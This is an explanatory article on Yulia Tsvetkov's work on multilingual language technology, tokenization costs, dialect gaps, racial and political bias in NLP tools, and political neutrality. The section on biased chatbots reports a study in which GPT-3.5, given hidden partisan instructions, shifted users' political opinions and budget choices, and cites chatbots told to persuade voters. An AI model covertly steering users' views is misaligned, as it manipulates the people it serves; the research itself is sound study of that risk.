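# Yulia Tsvetkov's views on responsible, equitable and pluralistic language technology

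## Who is Yulia Tsvetkov, and whom does she want language technology to serve?

Yulia Tsvetkov is an associate professor in the Allen School, the University of Washington's school of computing. She works in natural language processing (NLP), which builds computer systems to analyse, translate and produce human language. Her research covers language models, technology for many languages, and the ethics of both. Much of it starts from the complaint that the field builds its tools mainly for speakers of standard English.

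Tsvetkov grew up in Ukraine speaking Russian and Ukrainian, and moved to Israel in her teens. She earned her first degree at the Technion in Haifa, spent a couple of years in industry, found it boring, and returned to study for a master's at the University of Haifa with Shuly Wintner. Her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University was on multilingual NLP. She then spent eleven months as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with Dan Jurafsky, where she wanted to learn something completely new. She took up computational social science, and moved from there to gender bias and then to what she calls computational ethics. She joined Carnegie Mellon's faculty in 2017 and the University of Washington's in July 2021.

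Most of this account comes from Stanford's *Podcast episode* (2022), in which the linguist Chris Potts and his colleague David Lim interviewed Tsvetkov. She told them that she had also come to understand her multilingual work through her ethics work, because the goal of both is to make NLP "more accessible to disadvantaged communities".

The interview is the fullest record of her own speech, and it predates the release of ChatGPT by six months. Her lecture slides from autumn 2024 are also her own, though she may have included some questions to start an argument. Institutional biographies describe her aims in the third person, and an editor may have chosen the words. Most of her later work is joint papers, often with students as first authors, and the findings belong to all the coauthors.

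### The stated aims

Three undated web pages describe the aims of her work. Her research group, TsvetShop, promises practical solutions that combine machine learning with "insights into human languages and the people who speak them", but doesn't specify who should benefit. On the University of Washington's page *Yulia Tsvetkov*, the goal is to extend language technology "beyond individual populations and across language boundaries", making the tools "available to all users". Schmidt Sciences' page *Yulia Tsvetkov*, which lists her under a programme on the humanities and AI, has a longer version of the same sentence. It adds cultural boundaries, includes safety alongside ethics, and gives the goal as tools that are "more effective and equitable for all users".

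Availability and equity are different demands, since a company can open its model to every Telugu speaker in India and still charge them more than English speakers for the same conversation. The pages are undated, so we can't tell from them whether her aim grew over time. She was already speaking of equity in 2022, when she told the university in the Allen School's *NLP for all* that she wanted "more equitable and robust models" for people whom existing tools serve badly.

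### How a language model reads text

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. The text it first learns from is its pretraining data. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training process adjusts the model based on how its prediction differs from the real text. It therefore learns most about the languages that appear most often in its data.

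Those pieces are called tokens. Before the model sees a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into units from a fixed list, a step called tokenization. To make the list, developers usually start with the 256 possible bytes, the small units in which computers store text. They find the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a sample of text, add the merged pair to the list, and repeat until the list has perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 entries. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while Telugu words stay in fragments because they are rare in the sample. Each Telugu letter also starts as three bytes.

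### Her argument about languages

When a student asked in 2022 whether current models work better for some languages than others, Tsvetkov answered that the models are "really data hungry" and do best in languages with plentiful data, which tend to belong to communities that are already privileged. Researchers then obscure the problem by reporting averages, which combine very high scores for English and perhaps French with scores for a "very long tail" of languages that have neither good tools nor good translation. She told the Allen School that there are over 6,000 languages besides English, while models had learned mostly from "a certain English dialect".

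Potts wondered how the field would look if it had fixed on Russian instead of English. Tsvetkov doubted that this would have helped, since obsession with any single language would "get to the same result". But she agreed that the choice of English had shaped research, because English is "a typological outlier", a language whose structure is unusual among the world's languages. Potts noted that researchers working on English can split a text at the spaces and assume standard spelling. If they had started with Russian, he suggested, the analysis of word forms might be a huge field, and if they had started with Arabic, they might have worried about dialects from the beginning.

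Another student suggested that non-Latin scripts put languages at a disadvantage. Tsvetkov thought script "less of an issue" and mentioned Mandarin, which has plenty of data for tasks such as machine translation. She thought funding mattered more. Many researchers in the United States depend on funding from the National Science Foundation, companies and DARPA, the US military's research agency, and these funders favour languages of social and political importance.

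She was still hopeful, saying, "Today we are better off than we were previously". Researchers had nearly exhausted many English tasks and were turning to other languages, and models trained on several languages at once were helping low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few tools. Her main proposal was that researchers change evaluation to measure fairness across languages as well as accuracy.

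She gave no formula, but an invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose a test covers ten languages. System A answers 92% of the questions correctly in nine of them and 22% in the tenth, an average of 85%. System B scores 82% in all ten. A ranking by average puts A first, although it is nearly useless to speakers of the tenth language. Weighting the languages by population widens A's lead. If the tenth has 2% of the speakers, A's average rises to 90.6% while B's stays at 82%. Comparing the systems' lowest scores, 22% and 82%, reveals the problem. Somebody who wants the greatest benefit for the greatest number could use a fairness metric and still choose A, but they would see which speakers that choice serves badly.

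### What the same sentence costs

Companies that sell access to an LLM often charge by the token. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked how this pricing affects people who write in languages other than English. Tsvetkov is the last of the seven authors.

They first used ChatGPT's tokenizer to count the tokens in FLORES-200, a set of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages, so that differences in content could not explain differences in length. Languages in Latin script needed the fewest tokens, while languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many. At a fixed price per token, cost rises in proportion to the number of tokens. For most of the Indian languages with moderate amounts of data and a non-Latin script, the estimated cost was close to five times that of English. The team then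 ran real tasks and found that summarising news articles in Telugu or Amharic cost up to four times as much as in English.

High token counts also affected quality. ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens, including its answer. Adding a few worked examples to a prompt often improves results, and in most languages even one raised ChatGPT's scores. Most of the Telugu and Amharic articles took up too many tokens to leave room for one. The harm depends on the model, though, since BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model in the same study, gained nothing from examples in any language.

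Ahia and colleagues then compared costs with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. On all three tasks, costs were higher where development was lower, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.60. They call this a "doubled unfairness" because people in poorer countries pay more and often get worse results. The evidence for higher costs is stronger than the evidence for worse results. Quality rose with development in fact-checking, but it fell in one of the two summarisation tasks, and in the other the direction depended on the statistic used. This may be partly because summary scores are hard to compare between languages.

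To test whether unequal data explained why the counts differ so much, the team trained its own tokenizers on the same content in one language per script, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 entries. The gaps persisted. The team concluded that the counts depend on the properties of a language and its script as well as its share of the training text. This conclusion qualifies the answer Tsvetkov had given a year earlier.

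Newer tokenizers have changed the numbers a good deal. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for 25 combinations of language and script from India. The table gives some of the ratios to English, where 1 means the same number of tokens. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language and script | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B and 105B |
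|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Devanagari | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Telugu, Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Mizo, Latin | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia, Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali, Ol Chiki | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

GPT-5 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so the middle column applies to it too. The three researchers work for a company that has built a competing tokenizer, but anyone can repeat their counts with public tools. Their figure of 8.3 for Telugu is higher than the 2023 figure of five, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a tokenizer. The fall from 8.3 to 1.9 within their study is therefore a safer measure of progress than a comparison across studies.

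Mizo uses the Latin alphabet, but the table shows that it still needs nearly twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer. Santali has its own script, yet its ratio drops from 13.7 to 1.8 with a tokenizer built by a company that had Indian users in mind. Script does create a handicap, but how much of it remains seems to depend largely on whether anyone with money has cared about the language, which is close to what Tsvetkov said in 2022.

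African languages show a similar mixture. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, found that every one tested needed more tokens per word than English on each of eleven tokenizers. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the ratio to English was 1.85 for Yorùbá, 7.4 for Amharic and 8.9 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. On Google's Gemma 4, the ratio fell to 2.5 for Amharic but was still 8.7 for N'Ko. The largest ratios probably overstate the extra tokens needed for a whole conversation, because a language such as Amharic expresses in one word what takes several in English.

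A speaker who can choose between models can avoid part of the extra cost. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a customer-service bot costs about 57,000 rupees a month in English on GPT-4o, while the same bot in Marathi costs about 5,000 on Sarvam 105B. But cheap or open models don't always avoid it. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) found that technical tutoring material in Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as in English on GPT-4o, and 4.5 times as many on the open Qwen2.5 and Mistral tokenizers. They worry most about schools that depend on low-cost or offline tools.

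Tsvetkov's group published MAGNET, a fairer method of tokenization, in 2024, but *The Token Tax* (2025) lists it among approaches not yet standard in large multilingual models. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) add new tokens to a model that has already been trained, which would spare developers the expense of retraining it. They tested this on one small model and 12 languages, and the model's internal representation of a text often changed little.

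### Dialects inside a language

A score for "Arabic" or "Yorùbá" is itself an average over people who speak differently. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, on which Tsvetkov is a co-author, gathered existing data for ten text tasks and 281 language varieties, and sorted the varieties into 40 clusters of close relatives. They measured the gap between a standard variety *u* and another variety *v* as a share of the standard's score:

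gap = (score of *u* − score of *v*) / score of *u*

If a system scores 80 on the standard and 60 on a dialect, the gap is 25%. For each cluster, the team also reported the plain average, the average weighted by number of speakers, the lowest score and the spread, because either average can mislead by itself. These measures come close to the fairness metrics Tsvetkov had asked for two years earlier.

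Standard varieties of well-resourced languages mostly scored highest. In dependency parsing, which means working out how the words in a sentence relate, the best score was 94.4 for Brazilian Portuguese and the worst was 9.0 for Mbyá Guaraní, an indigenous language of Brazil. Further training on a variety's own data did not reliably help, since good data existed for some varieties and hardly any for others. The average parsing gap within clusters rose from 15.7% when the model had trained on English alone to 26.4% after training on each variety. Question answering showed only small gaps within languages. The benchmark is a poor guide to current systems because most of its results come from two models dating from 2019 and 2020, and its data sets vary in quality.

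The group collected new data for one language, Yorùbá, which has about 47 million speakers, most of them in Nigeria. For *Voices Unheard*, Ahia, Aremu and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers to put 1,506 standard Yorùbá sentences into three regional dialects, Ìjẹ̀bú, Ifẹ̀ and Ìlàjẹ. They also recorded about three hours of speech in the standard dialect and two of the regional ones. They scored translation into English with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Google Translate scored 43 on standard Yorùbá, 18 on Ìjẹ̀bú, 17 on Ifẹ̀ and 13 on Ìlàjẹ.

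The team then trained a small open translation model further on about 800 sentences per dialect. Its BLEU scores overtook Google Translate's on all three regional dialects, though Google stayed well ahead on the standard dialect. Human raters also preferred the small model for Ifẹ̀ and Ìjẹ̀bú, but they still preferred Google for Ìlàjẹ. Two translators or linguists per dialect had produced the text in six to eight weeks. A modest grant could fund data on that scale, which again suggests that a lack of funding is much of the obstacle.

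### How far the gaps persist in 2026

The best models have improved greatly since these studies. On *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in mathematics in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages. Its science scores were almost equal, while its reading comprehension score fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in low-resource languages. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did far worse in the low-resource languages.

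The two groups of models differ just as sharply in translation. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by sending texts through a sequence of languages and back, then checking what had survived. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93.0 on sequences of well-resourced languages and 79.4 on low-resource ones. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B averaged 79.0 and 27.8.

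Gaps between languages also remain when models work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), with three attempts allowed, Claude 4.7 Opus scored 9.1 points lower in ten other languages than in English, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.8 points lower. When Claude had to succeed on all three attempts, its gap grew to 17.5 points. A user writing in another language could often get the task done eventually, but could rely on the agent less. *LoWAgent* (2026), which tests agents that use websites and included the newer GPT-6 Luna, also found lower scores in low-resource languages. For most models, the largest drop was in Amharic.

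Tsvetkov's optimism about multilingual models holds up fairly well, at least for the strongest general ones, but a model labelled multilingual may still perform poorly. In *Left Behind* (2026), models scored 13.8 to 16.7 points lower in Kazakh and Mongolian than in English, and the one model designed for many languages did worst, answering in a related language instead of the correct one.

All these results concern languages that have a test. FLORES-200, the source of much of the evidence, leaves out Bodo, Dogri and Konkani, three of India's official languages. In the Stanford interview, Tsvetkov spoke of "a couple thousand languages just in Africa" without any tools, while Somide's study covers twenty African languages. Most of the others have no scores, so averages leave them out.

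## What harms does she see in language models, and does she think bias can be removed?

Tsvetkov thinks language models harm other people besides speakers of neglected languages. She told undergraduates in her 2024 lecture *Safety of LLMs* that the danger comes from a mismatch between what users and developers expect of a model and what it can do. People already rely on models for high-stakes work that the models do badly. Models are also capable enough in other ways for people to misuse them.

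Her examples of premature use include job application screening, loan and parole decisions, social work and medical insurance approvals. She spent longest on medicine, citing a study in which GPT-4o and Llama-3 wrote 100 summaries of medical notes. Almost all contained invented or wrong details. GPT-4o's 50 summaries had 327 inconsistencies about medical events and 114 reasoning errors. She also objected to exam-style tests because they give the model every relevant fact at once, whereas real patients leave things out or ask the wrong question. ChatGPT rarely asked for more information. She said accuracy falls by as much as 26.5% when a model lacks the full history.

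Her examples of misuse are bots that manipulate opinion, deepfakes, scams, cyberattacks, and the mass collection of people's conversations and web searches. The word "mismatch" fits these cases less well, because a fraudster whose scam letter works has judged the model correctly. It is the developer, who had other uses in mind, whose expectation was mistaken.

She ended by predicting that models would become "more powerful and accurate", so defences against malicious use would need more thought. Models have improved, so some of her claims about their weaknesses are now out of date. Her medical figures come from models of 2024 or earlier and are a poor guide to those of late 2026. She also listed "limited reasoning abilities" among the causes of false answers, but that description hardly fits Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 99.2 in English mathematics on the *DeepSEA* benchmark.

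### Names in child protection files

For social work, Tsvetkov used her own research. In *Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (2023), Field, Coston and colleagues, with Tsvetkov as the last of seven authors, studied 3.1 million notes about families from one unnamed US county. Caseworkers, supervisors and service providers wrote the notes between about 2010 and 2020. Agencies want software to search such notes because nobody has time to read them all. Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (2025) counts at least 26 jurisdictions that have considered or used AI tools in child protection.

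The team tested four programs for named entity recognition, which picks out the names of people in a text. They checked which client names from the county's records appeared in the notes, then measured what share of those names each program found. All four found significantly more of the white clients' names. In case notes, the widely used program spaCy found 72.8% of white clients' first names and 61.5% of Black clients'. The best program found 98.0% and 96.2%.

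That program missed 3.8% of Black clients' first names and 2.0% of white clients', a gap of only 1.8 percentage points but nearly twice the error rate. For full names in the same notes, it missed 2.8% and 1.1%, respectively. Better software narrowed the gap in percentage points but was still more likely to miss Black clients' names. The programs tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as Precious.

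Tsvetkov and her coauthors infer a possible harm to Black children whom a court orders removed from home. A caseworker who needs to find a relative quickly might search the notes with the software instead of reading them. If the software overlooks more Black relatives, more Black children may go to group homes or to strangers when a relative could have taken them. In the lecture, Tsvetkov rightly called this case "hypothetical", since the study measured missed names and did not follow any placements.

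Field and colleagues also tested a system that predicts whether a child will leave home within two years. The county already used a tool like this based on structured data, such as earlier referrals, and the team added words from the notes. They found no overall increase in racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the system flagged as high-risk fell slightly, from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

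The result is less reassuring for the families who had notes. Among them, the gap in false alarms between Black and white children widened from 2.7 to 6.2 points, although the system became better at spotting the Black children who later left home. The existence of notes tended to raise the predicted risk, so families could be investigated repeatedly because they had been investigated before. The team considered surveillance, privacy and the difficulty of contesting a score more pressing than racial bias in this use.

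In the lecture, Tsvetkov reported that software for linking mentions of the same person or problem found more "problems" in notes about Black families, and she warned of unfair scrutiny. She presented this more firmly than the evidence supports. The main comparison used only 80 notes, and according to the paper, the differences are generally not statistically significant.

### Following political bias from text to decisions

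The named entity recognition example shows a bias but not its source. Tsvetkov's other autumn lecture, *Language Models under the Microscope*, traces one kind of bias from the pretraining data through the model to a downstream task, a practical use such as detecting hate speech. The lecture's main source is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023), on which she is the last of four authors.

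The team measured the political leanings of 14 models with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, such as one that a company's only social responsibility is to make a profit for its shareholders. The test gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. For models that fill in blanks, the team added "I [blank] with this statement" after each statement and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". Models that write text answered freely ten times, and separate software judged whether each answer agreed. On a chart with the two scores as axes, the models fell in all four quarters. Older BERT models were generally more socially conservative than GPT models, perhaps because they had learned more from books and less from the web, and GPT-4 was the most liberal of all.

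To find out whether the training text causes such leanings, the team further trained copies of two models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news or Reddit. The team first removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful. Training on partisan text generally moved the models towards that text's leaning. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit text, but most shifts were much smaller. Text from after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017 usually pushed models further from the centre than earlier text did. Training for longer, or with more partisan text, did not produce extreme models.

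The team then trained RoBERTa and four of its partisan copies to detect hate speech and misinformation. They used the same examples for all five, so any differences must come from the partisan text or from chance in training. The overall scores were close. They ranged from 88.3% to 88.8% on one hate speech dataset, and on misinformation the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 86.0%, compared with 88.8% for the original.

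The scores also varied by the group targeted. On hate speech against LGBTQ+ people, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2 and the copy trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.4. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning news copy scored lower, at 86.2 compared with 86.9. These gaps are small, and the pattern isn't uniform. On hate speech against men, the copy trained on right-leaning news scored best and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit scored worst.

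When detecting misinformation, left-leaning copies were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with sources such as CNN and the *New York Times*, while right-leaning copies did the opposite. Tsvetkov showed her students two statements that fact-checkers had rated false. Both left-leaning copies accepted Bernie Sanders's claim about water prices in Flint, and both right-leaning copies accepted Trump's claim about record crime. A platform that used either kind of model would apply a double standard that would be hard to detect from the model's average accuracy.

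### Why she says data cannot be "sanitized"

Tsvetkov concluded in the lecture that "we cannot 'sanitize' the data or fully 'debias' models", and that no language model can be entirely free from bias. This is because the text that caused the shifts was mostly everyday news and discussion, which a filter for toxic language would leave in. To remove the political leaning, someone would have to decide which legitimate opinions a model may not learn from. Feng and colleagues warn that such filtering risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation.

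They suggest two other responses. Developers could choose extra training text to suit a task, such as text critical of white supremacy for a system that looks for white supremacist posts, or combine models with different leanings. The combined partisan models scored 90.9% on misinformation, against 88.6% for the best single partisan model. Tsvetkov ended her lecture by pointing to Modular Pluralism, a later system built from several models.

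The experiments show that ordinary partisan text can bias a model politically and that this bias can affect its decisions. The team never tried to debias a model, so the experiments don't show that debiasing must fail. The claim that bias can't be removed entirely rests on the argument that no selection of opinions is neutral. That argument is good, but it leaves open how much bias a careful developer could remove.

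### Can a questionnaire measure a model's politics?

The measurement has drawn serious criticism. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested ten chat models on the same 62 statements. When they offered the four official answers but didn't require the models to choose one, most of the GPT models never did. Most earlier researchers had avoided this by ordering the model to pick, which makes it take a side it wouldn't take by default.

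Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the team asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its position on the chart shifted by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. When they asked for a short essay or blog post with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements. Mistral, an open model, switched on 23. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in the settings where people use them, trying many wordings, and limiting any claim to the setting tested.

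The study by Feng and colleagues is less open to this criticism than most. Of the 12 studies using the test that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, it was one of only two that let models answer in their own words. It also tried six paraphrases of the prompts and statements. But GPT-2 was the least stable model in those checks, and it is one of the two models whose shifts the team reported after partisan training.

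*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) partly defends the questionnaire. It concedes that fixed answers can't capture open-ended reasoning, but argues that a consistent scale is useful for comparing many models. It also relies on earlier work in which models leaned in the same direction on different political tests. That fits one of Röttger and colleagues' own results, since both models in their paraphrase test stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording. The questionnaire may therefore be adequate for finding a model's broad political direction but poor for finding its exact position.

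The criticism weakens claims such as "GPT-4 is the most liberal language model" much more than it weakens the claim about unfair decisions. That claim rests on the hate speech and misinformation results, which compare copies of RoBERTa trained on different text and don't depend on a questionnaire.

### What biased models do to the people who use them

A biased model might do little harm if people ignored it. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by asking Americans to discuss politics with a chatbot. Tsvetkov, the eighth of nine authors, said in her lecture that the study had 300 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans. The published study has 299 because the team removed one person who had typed nonsense.

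The team randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical left" Democrat, a "radical right" Republican or a neutral citizen. Participants didn't know that the model might be biased. In one task, they gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after talking to the chatbot. The topics included covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and the Lacey Act, a wildlife law from 1900. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and revised their budget after discussing it with the chatbot. They had to send at least three messages in each task, and sent about five on average.

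On conservative topics, Democrats who used the conservative version were more likely to shift towards the conservative position than Democrats who used the neutral one, with odds about 2.7 times as high (coefficient 0.98). Republicans who used the conservative version didn't differ significantly from those who used the neutral one, perhaps because they already agreed with it. The liberal version moved both parties in a liberal direction. On liberal topics, the conservative version reduced support in both parties, but the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, which also moved people in a liberal direction.

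The budgets changed too. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The versions used similar persuasion techniques but emphasized different considerations. The conservative one, for instance, focused more on security.

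The lecture and the published paper differ on whether recognizing bias reduces its effect, which matters for the remedy. Tsvetkov told students that suspecting bias "slightly reduces" its effect. Fisher and colleagues report no significant effect of noticing bias in either task, though their study may have been too small to detect one. In the October 2024 preprint, *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 64% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans noticed the bias, compared with 54% of both groups in the published version. The average budget changes were the same in both versions, but the margins of error were larger in the published one. For the Democrats' education cut, the 95% interval widened from 5.3–6.0 points to 2.4–9.0 points.

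Both the lecture and the published discussion also contain the claim that people moved even more when the chatbot shared their politics, but the results don't support it well. The largest budget changes came from people whose chatbot opposed their politics, and Republicans with a conservative chatbot showed no significant extra movement on conservative topics.

Later work suggests that models other than GPT-3.5, and chatbots without partisan instructions, can also influence opinions. In experiments described in Science News's *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot told to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8.3 percentage points, and one told to supply plenty of facts moved them by almost 11. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it was told to use facts. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbot summaries of historical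 events shifted readers' opinions even though the summaries weren't designed to persuade.

### Would AI education protect people?

Tsvetkov suggested that AI education "could be a more robust strategy" than changing the models, since models can't be fully debiased and people in the user study with prior AI knowledge seemed less affected. The published paper makes a similar suggestion.

The study can't establish that AI knowledge weakens people's response to the chatbot, because the researchers randomly assigned only the chatbots. They measured AI knowledge by asking people after the tasks whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. Among those who said they knew more, the Democrats were younger (34 on average, compared with 40) and the Republicans were more likely to hold degrees. Any of these differences might explain a weaker response, and some people may have overestimated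 their knowledge.

The statistical evidence is also thin. AI knowledge was clearly associated only with Democrats' opinions on conservative topics. In the budget task, its association approached significance for one spending area in each party. Fisher and colleagues added AI knowledge to their model as a control variable, as they describe it, so the coefficient of −0.79 in the Democrats' result means that Democrats who knew more about AI moved in a more liberal direction overall. To show that knowledge protects people from both kinds of biased chatbot, they would need to compare the chatbots' effects on people with more and less knowledge. Fisher and colleagues call the finding "hypothesis-generating rather than conclusive".

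The result on noticing bias weakens the case for education, since only teaching people to spot a slanted chatbot might not help them resist it. A direct test would give a random half of the participants a short course on how models work and compare how far the same chatbots shifted each half's opinions. Until somebody runs that test, there's little reason to prefer education to changes in the models, and no obvious reason to choose only one.

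### If neutrality is impossible, what should developers aim for?

Tsvetkov is also the eighth of twelve authors of the position paper *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025), which defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. The paper argues that no point on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position. Silence isn't neutral either, since it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and even a commitment to neutrality endorses particular values, such as tolerance. The paper also describes technical obstacles, including slanted data, the opinions of the people who rate a model's answers, and the randomness of its output.

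They still think a model can be more or less neutral, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, each with a drawback.

| Approximation | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | The choice of facts can imply a view |
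| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels the bias in its answer | The answer can still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers can't suit the individual |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
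| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | Disclosure doesn't remove them |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among models with different leanings | Answers conflict, and unsafe models may spread |

The team tested the first four on models available in early 2025, using question formats from Röttger and colleagues. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it on 20.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, although the researchers wanted direct answers to these. The researchers chose the desired behaviour for each kind of question. GPT-4o classified all the responses, including its own, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time.

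A sceptic could ask what the eight methods approximate if no neutral point exists. Fisher, Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower neutrality may be achievable among people who already accept values such as tolerance. A developer could then defend a method as fair by those values without claiming to be apolitical.

The paper's most concrete proposal is a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on several dimensions, with separate versions for different countries. The label would help people choose a model, but the user study gives reason to doubt that it would protect them from the model's influence afterwards. The paper concedes that biased models can influence people who know about the bias.

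## How does she say researchers should anticipate misuse and bias?

Tsvetkov thinks researchers can build bias into a system when they define its task. Her main example is hate speech detection, which she discussed at length in the Stanford interview of May 2022. She also gave her fullest account of ethics review, data release and oversight in that interview.

### What researchers got wrong about hate speech

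Tsvetkov objected to nearly every step of the early work on hate speech detection, as Chris Potts described it. Researchers saw that hate speech was ruining people's lives online, so they paid crowdworkers to label individual tweets and trained programs on the labels.

She thought a yes-or-no label was a mistake because hate speech is the extreme end of a range that includes condescension and objectification. She also thought it was a mistake to label single sentences, because "who says what to whom" matters. The same words can be an attack from a stranger and a joke between friends. Both the annotators who label the data and the researchers who define hate speech bring their own biases. The data may also be unrepresentative, because platforms remove many examples before researchers can collect them.

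Norms also differ between communities. Tsvetkov's example was the phrase "Linux time", which breaks the norms of a community devoted to Microsoft. She thought an objective measure might be possible for one narrow kind of speech in one community, but that it would have little use elsewhere.

People who want to spread hate also adapt to the filters. Tsvetkov shows her students a leaked handbook for trolls, whose authors recommend code words because extreme language gets people banned quickly. Classifiers and even annotators may not recognise the code words. Other people replace letters with numbers or Cyrillic characters. A system trained on a fixed set of examples will therefore fall behind.

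She advised researchers to study a wider variety of subtler problems and build new benchmarks for them. However, her own group's 2023 study of partisan models still used an older method, scoring the models on hate speech data with fixed labels.

### Disagreement as a signal

Researchers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. If two of five annotators find a comment offensive, the comment is labeled harmless and their objections are discarded. Tsvetkov wanted to use such disagreements to find comments that deserve a closer look. In her experience, annotators agree about open hatred and plain friendliness, but their ratings of a slightly biased comment are "all over the place".

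She tried this in *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019), on which she is the last of four authors. A microaggression is a comment or action that subtly, and often unconsciously, expresses prejudice against a marginalised group. One of the paper's examples is "For a female, you've got backbone." Google's Perspective tool gave such comments low toxicity scores, and this one scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

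The team focused on gender. Crowdworkers imagined that they had written a Reddit post, read a reply to it, and rated how offensive the reply was on a seven-point scale. They also reported their gender. For each reply, the team compared the average rating from men with the average from women and non-binary people.

This measure is narrower than the general disagreement Tsvetkov described in the interview. If three men rate a reply 1, 1 and 2, and three women rate it 4, 5 and 5, the gap between the group averages is 3.3 points. If the ratings in both groups were 1, 4 and 6, people would still disagree, but the gap would be zero.

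The team trained one classifier to predict this gap and another to predict plain offensiveness. Crowdworkers rated the 2,000 posts that the classifiers ranked highest, and the researchers read the 120 with the largest gaps. Thirteen of these (10.8%) were microaggressions, compared with six of 200 random posts (3%).

The search clearly beat random sampling, but the gap classifier did no better than the simpler offensiveness classifier. The gap classifier supplied six of the 13 microaggressions and the offensiveness classifier seven. Breitfeller and colleagues suspect that this is because men found many known microaggressions more offensive than women did, even though women found them more offensive on average. The gap classifier had learned to detect only posts that offended women more.

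Tsvetkov wanted to use such tools for more than deleting comments. Many people who make biased remarks think they are complimenting someone, so a tool could point out the bias to those who want to know.

She acknowledged that her approach creates a privacy problem but offered no solution. To judge a remark, annotators may need to know who the speakers are and how they relate to each other. Researchers also need to know the annotators' backgrounds. The microaggressions team limited what it collected by asking about gender but not whether people were transgender. It chose gender partly because the crowdworking platform had plenty of women. Balancing the group by religion or sexual orientation would probably have required targeted recruiting, so the method is hardest to use for some of the minorities it could help.

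### Who reviews the ethics of research?

At the time of the interview, Tsvetkov co-chaired the ethics committee of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. Conferences relied on technical reviewers to flag papers for separate ethics review. She thought the biggest problem was that nobody had trained the reviewers to do this, so they flagged harmless papers and missed harmful ones.

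Potts thought the mistakes followed a pattern. He said a paper on microaggressions attracts reviewers who care about ethics and examine it closely, while a paper on "NLP for the war machine" may go to reviewers who never raise ethical concerns. Tsvetkov agreed that people trying to work on ethics get the most scrutiny and that careless authors can escape it. She recalled a funding proposal of theirs that failed after reviewers became "very, very emotional".

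Neither gave figures. Both work on sensitive topics, so they may notice unfair scrutiny of such work more than leniency toward other work. A conference could test the claim by having trained ethics reviewers count the problems in a random sample of unflagged papers.

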